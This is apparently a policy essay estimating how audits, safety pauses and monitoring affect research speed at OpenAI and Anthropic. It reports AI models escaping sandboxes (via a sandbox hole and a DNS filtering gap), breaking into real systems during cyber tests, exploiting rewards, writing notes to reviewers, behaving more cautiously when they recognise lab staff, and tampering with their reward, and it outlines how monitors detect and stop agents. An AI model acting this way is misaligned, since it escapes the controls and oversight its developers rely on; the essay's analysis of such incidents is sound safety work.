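The harder disagreement is about who decides what to remove. Amodei would give evaluators embedded at Anthropic the right to publish their findings, but the company would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company which starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The lawyer Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

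Some redactions plainly protect the public, so Chiodo's objection goes too far if it means that auditors should be able to publish anything. Edwards's worry is harder to dismiss, since "proprietary" could cover almost any fact about a model. SB 53 suggests a partial remedy by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. A regulator could then compare the redacted and full versions, so a company that had hidden an embarrassing result would risk exposure.

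### Whether auditors can keep up

The subject of an audit can change within weeks, as Astra's documentation shows. OpenAI published it with the model on 3 September 2026. By 29 September, the company had clarified what its alignment tests could show, corrected a set of health results, updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added two more models and a line of always-on agents. An auditor who began on release day and took six weeks would have reported on a product range that had already changed. AISI, which had limited time, could not complete its tests of how well monitors detect Astra's misbehaviour when it works as an agent.

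At any time, a company needs roughly T / R audit teams, where T is the length of an audit and R is the time between releases. If an audit takes twelve weeks and a company releases something significant every four weeks, it needs three teams. At that rate, the six signatories of the Accord would need 18 in total. Chiodo thinks an audit team should have an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Auditors would have to hire these experts from the same small labour market as developers. They could reduce the load by examining a company's training and monitoring processes once and then checking only what had changed, though a small change in training can have large effects.

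Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside the company would provide that access and let them begin before a model is finished. But Chiodo expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to become reluctant to criticise them, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". To reduce this risk, companies could rotate evaluators and let a public body pay them, though rotated evaluators would know the systems less well. Publishing findings would also help, because outside scientists could notice when an evaluator's conclusions were milder than the evidence.

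A model may also behave differently for auditors than for customers. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied what they told them about the person asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length for employees of AI laboratories. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer write this down, so auditors can't tell from the reasoning when it happens. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's work when it has no indication that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that such samples don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors could both run tests and sample real work, but sampling means reading customers' conversations, so the developer would also have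 to protect customers' privacy.

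## Whether the requirements slow research in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their research for safety reasons during 2026, so the estimates can now be compared with actual delays. Most of the pauses lasted days or weeks. The companies usually paused because they could not reliably contain or monitor a model, and seldom because they were waiting for someone to explain how it worked.

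### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had withdrawn one model from internal use before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It had trained the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit what it could reach. It then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's tests had not covered behaviour like this. The company built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

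After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, engineers hardened the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring.

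The two weeks were only part of the delay. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. A significant number of Astra workloads also had to wait while engineers moved them to more strictly isolated systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI describes the overall effect as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

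The next pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent working on an information-retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the lookup service that turns website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (roughly "OpenAI pauses frontier model training again", 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company abandoned the run that led to the escape and planned a new one with more alignment training.

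OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's delays

In February, Anthropic's engineers noticed that during reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

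By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their tools and graders) faster than it could check them. It also found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

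The delays in August had a different cause. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic paused cyber tests of unreleased models by outside parties and briefly paused its own. It also paused training in the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of the month.

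In its longest recorded delay, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press. The company wanted to improve security and alignment and, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), to replace some dependencies on outside suppliers. Smaller research projects continued.

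### Containment or understanding

| What the developer stopped | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training (February) | Three days discarded | Faulty rewards |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments (April) | About a month | Faulty rewards and code |
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Not stated | Behaviour that tests had missed |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for deployment (summer) | Two weeks | Containment and monitoring |
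| OpenAI: Astra workloads | Varied | Containment |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Too little evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments (August) | Several weeks | Containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI: work on its newest models (September) | Eleven days | Containment |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Not stated | Unauthorised behaviour |
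| Anthropic: next pretraining run (November) | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

OpenAI's largest run is the clearest case of a delay caused by poor understanding. The company didn't know how the model would behave and wanted evidence before continuing, but it wasn't missing a safeguard. With GPT-6.1 Astra, researchers had already seen the unwanted behaviour, so they needed a way to change it more than they needed an explanation. None of the ten delays came from a rule requiring someone to explain the network's computation first.

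The two kinds of cause are hard to separate completely. A developer can contain a model it doesn't understand if the sandbox is secure, but that security matters so much because nobody can predict what the model will try. Training in the abandoned September run had already penalised escapes of this kind, and the agent escaped anyway. If OpenAI had had strong grounds to expect the training to work, it could have treated a gap in DNS filtering as an ordinary bug and fixed it overnight.

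### Eleven days in proportion

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If all progress stops for d days, the horizon afterwards is lower than it would have been by a factor of

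2^(d/110)

Eleven days is 0.1 of a doubling, so the factor is 1.07. A model that would have managed 27-hour tasks, about the best that public models now reach, would manage 25-hour tasks. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, or 0.23 of a doubling, and Anthropic's six weeks are 0.38 of a doubling. These figures assume that all work stopped, but both companies kept other research going.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are a poor guide to real work. At an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured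 on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. If growth is that much slower, eleven days is an even smaller share of a doubling time.

The calculation leaves out some large items. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for eleven days would cost about $53 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, although a developer can often use the chips for other work. OpenAI also lost whatever training the abandoned run had completed, which could easily have taken longer than the pause. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April. If all of them stayed for three months, that was about 38 person-years of work, and most new product features had to wait during that time.

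Some of the delay from the August pause may not reach customers for months, because a pause in training affects models that are not yet released. Astra came out 16 days after the announcement. According to The Rundown AI, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release great models soon and that the pause "impacts further out releases".

### The running cost of monitoring and review

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the inference compute it covers, though the share varies substantially between workloads. Simple detectors read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute the more serious a case looks. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within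 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic described similar monitors in August but did not publish how much compute they use.

A developer's total overhead depends on how much of its compute the monitors cover. Write m for that share. The overhead factor is then

k = 1 + 0.2m

Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt each task. If monitored inference were half of all the compute for a new model, k would be 1.1, a delay of about 22 days if training compute grows fivefold a year. That is twice as long as the September pause, which attracted far more attention. As long as k stays at 1.1, the delay doesn't accumulate, and every later model also arrives about 22 days late.

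The Astra release extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring overhead, so OpenAI has to fund the compute from revenue or take it from research. The investigators probably account for most of the 20% overhead, so better detectors at the first stage could reduce it, as they did for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers.

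Internal reviews also take calendar time. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, and it now requires a review at each step from research to staff use to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI has not said how long its internal reviews typically take.

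A review before staff use could delay research more than a review before release, because OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents. If a new model would make them 10% faster, holding it back for ten days would set research back by one day's work at the old pace. Customers would wait the full ten days if their release moved back too.

### When understanding saved time

The February rollback, which lost three days of training, is the best-documented example of monitoring saving work. A late discovery might have lost much more. Suppose a model starts exploiting a reward on day 20 of a 60-day run. Engineers who notice on day 23 repeat three days, but if they notice only at the end, they may have to repeat 40. Anthropic had detected the same tendency in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training. The clue in February was in code comments and replies, so finding it required attentive monitoring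 but no access to activations.

The April freeze may also have made up for part of the delay it caused. If a tenth of the environments were useless and each took an equal share of compute, removing or repairing them would increase useful compute by about 11%. At current growth rates, that gain equals about 24 days of growth if reinforcement learning takes all the compute, and less if it takes only part. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic did not publish how much compute the flawed environments used or how badly each one failed. The freeze also applied only to changes to the environments, not to training as a whole.

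Flawed environments can do harm beyond wasting compute. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have pointed to their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the recent incidents. Anthropic tested this idea by training a large model on 80 real environments that other models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. A normal training run would have a smaller share of flawed environments, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment. But if bad rewards cause even some of the incidents that lead to pauses, finding those rewards early saves weeks.

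Reading a model's reasoning has also helped researchers correct measurements. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. If a model passes 60 of 100 tests but cheats on ten of those 60, a researcher who counts them all will overestimate the training method that produced the model, and may spend months building on the wrong method.

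The clearest example from interpretability is the search for why Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered in Russian. Researchers used descriptions of the model's activations to trace the problem to half-translated training examples. Engineers might have found those examples anyway by searching the data, and nobody has reported how much time the descriptions saved.

Pachocki's main historical example is human-feedback training. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A common version estimates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as

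1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of 2 points means a preference of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as its reward. If people prefer answers that follow instructions and avoid harm, the same training improves usefulness and safety together. Pachocki calls it key to training the early AI assistants, and he considers most concrete progress on alignment and monitoring to have been "very intertwined with general AI progress".

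### Requirements and ordinary engineering

These gains support a requirement only if developers would not have made them anyway. Companies would have adopted human-feedback training without any safety rule, because they needed assistants that people wanted to use. Readable reasoning was also a by-product of efforts to improve performance. But the decision not to grade that reasoning did constrain developers, and it helped keep the reasoning useful for finding faults.

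Correcting exploitable rewards is also ordinary engineering, since a coding model that cheats its tests is a bad product. But ordinary incentives may not be enough. At Anthropic, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. During the freeze, Anthropic adopted a rule that every environment must be recertified before use, which makes it harder to skip a check under time pressure. The requirement probably made the checks more thorough, though most of the methods came from ordinary engineering.

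OpenAI's long-running model is a mixed case. The pause revealed that the model became worse at remembering instructions as it worked. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer and should also make it more useful. OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix the problem eventually, but the decision to pause gave it a reason to fix it then.

Other measures in the same period were unlikely to speed up research, so the gains from understanding models do not automatically offset the work that security requires. Anthropic's safeguards against accidentally training on the chain of thought protect monitoring but do not obviously make the model more capable. Moving workloads to isolated systems took engineering time and made some experiments harder to run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training models in an "offline world" with no live internet, which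 engineers have to build and maintain.

### Confidence in monitoring as a bottleneck

Pachocki expects general AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He thinks better monitors, including ones trained with direct access to a model's internals, may ease the problem. There is also a simple reason to expect it to grow. Suppose each generation of models needs a days of capability work followed by b days of work to establish that it is safe to continue. If AI speeds up the first by a factor s and the second by a factor u, a generation takes

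T = a/s + b/u

If a generation takes 100 days of capability work (a) and 20 days of safety work (b), safety work takes a sixth of the time. That share stays the same if AI speeds up both equally. If AI makes capability work four times as fast and leaves safety work unchanged, a generation takes 25 + 20 = 45 days, and safety work takes 44% of it. Anthropic had a small version of this problem in spring, when automated review flagged environments faster than people could judge the flags.

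The record so far only partly supports the forecast. OpenAI held back its largest run for lack of evidence, which is the kind of delay Pachocki has in mind. But most of the other stoppages ended once engineers had repaired a sandbox or installed a monitor, and OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in its monitorability.

This kind of bottleneck exists only if developers refuse to bypass it. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition the company itself judges. Pressure from rivals could make it confident sooner. Pachocki's forecast is therefore partly a prediction about how strictly he and his colleagues will apply their own standard. It is likely to come true if they apply it strictly and automated checking improves more slowly than automated research.

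### What developers would have to publish

Public measures of progress don't show whether the requirements slow research overall. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That period includes the February rollback and the April freeze, so neither prevented a large acceleration. But progress might have been faster without them, and METR thinks AI assistance probably caused much of the gain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. Eleven days are about 3% of the 13 months to November 2026, far too little to detect within that range.

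Developers would have to supply a log of each stoppage, recording its dates, the workloads affected, the compute left idle or moved elsewhere, the staff time and the condition for resuming. They should also publish the training and release dates they had planned beforehand, because a two-week pause may delay a model by two weeks, by two months or not at all. Without such a log, outsiders learn about delays when a company chooses to mention them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed its safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training environments, which is compatible with the earlier statement but not something a reader would have guessed from it.

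The missing number for monitoring is m, the share of a developer's compute that the monitors cover. Counts of alerts, false alarms and hours stopped would show how much staff time monitoring takes. To estimate the savings, developers would need to record when each training fault began, when someone found it, which tool revealed it and how much training they had to repeat.

Developers could not tell from even complete logs what would have happened without the checks, so they would also need experiments. They could train pairs of smaller models, one on environments that had passed review and one on the unreviewed set, using the same total compute for each and counting the compute spent on review in the first model's total. Comparing how often the two models succeeded on new tasks without cheating would show whether the review was worth the compute it used. Anthropic has done a related experiment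 with its 80 flawed environments, but it reported how badly the model behaved, not how much the flawed training had reduced its ability to complete tasks without cheating.
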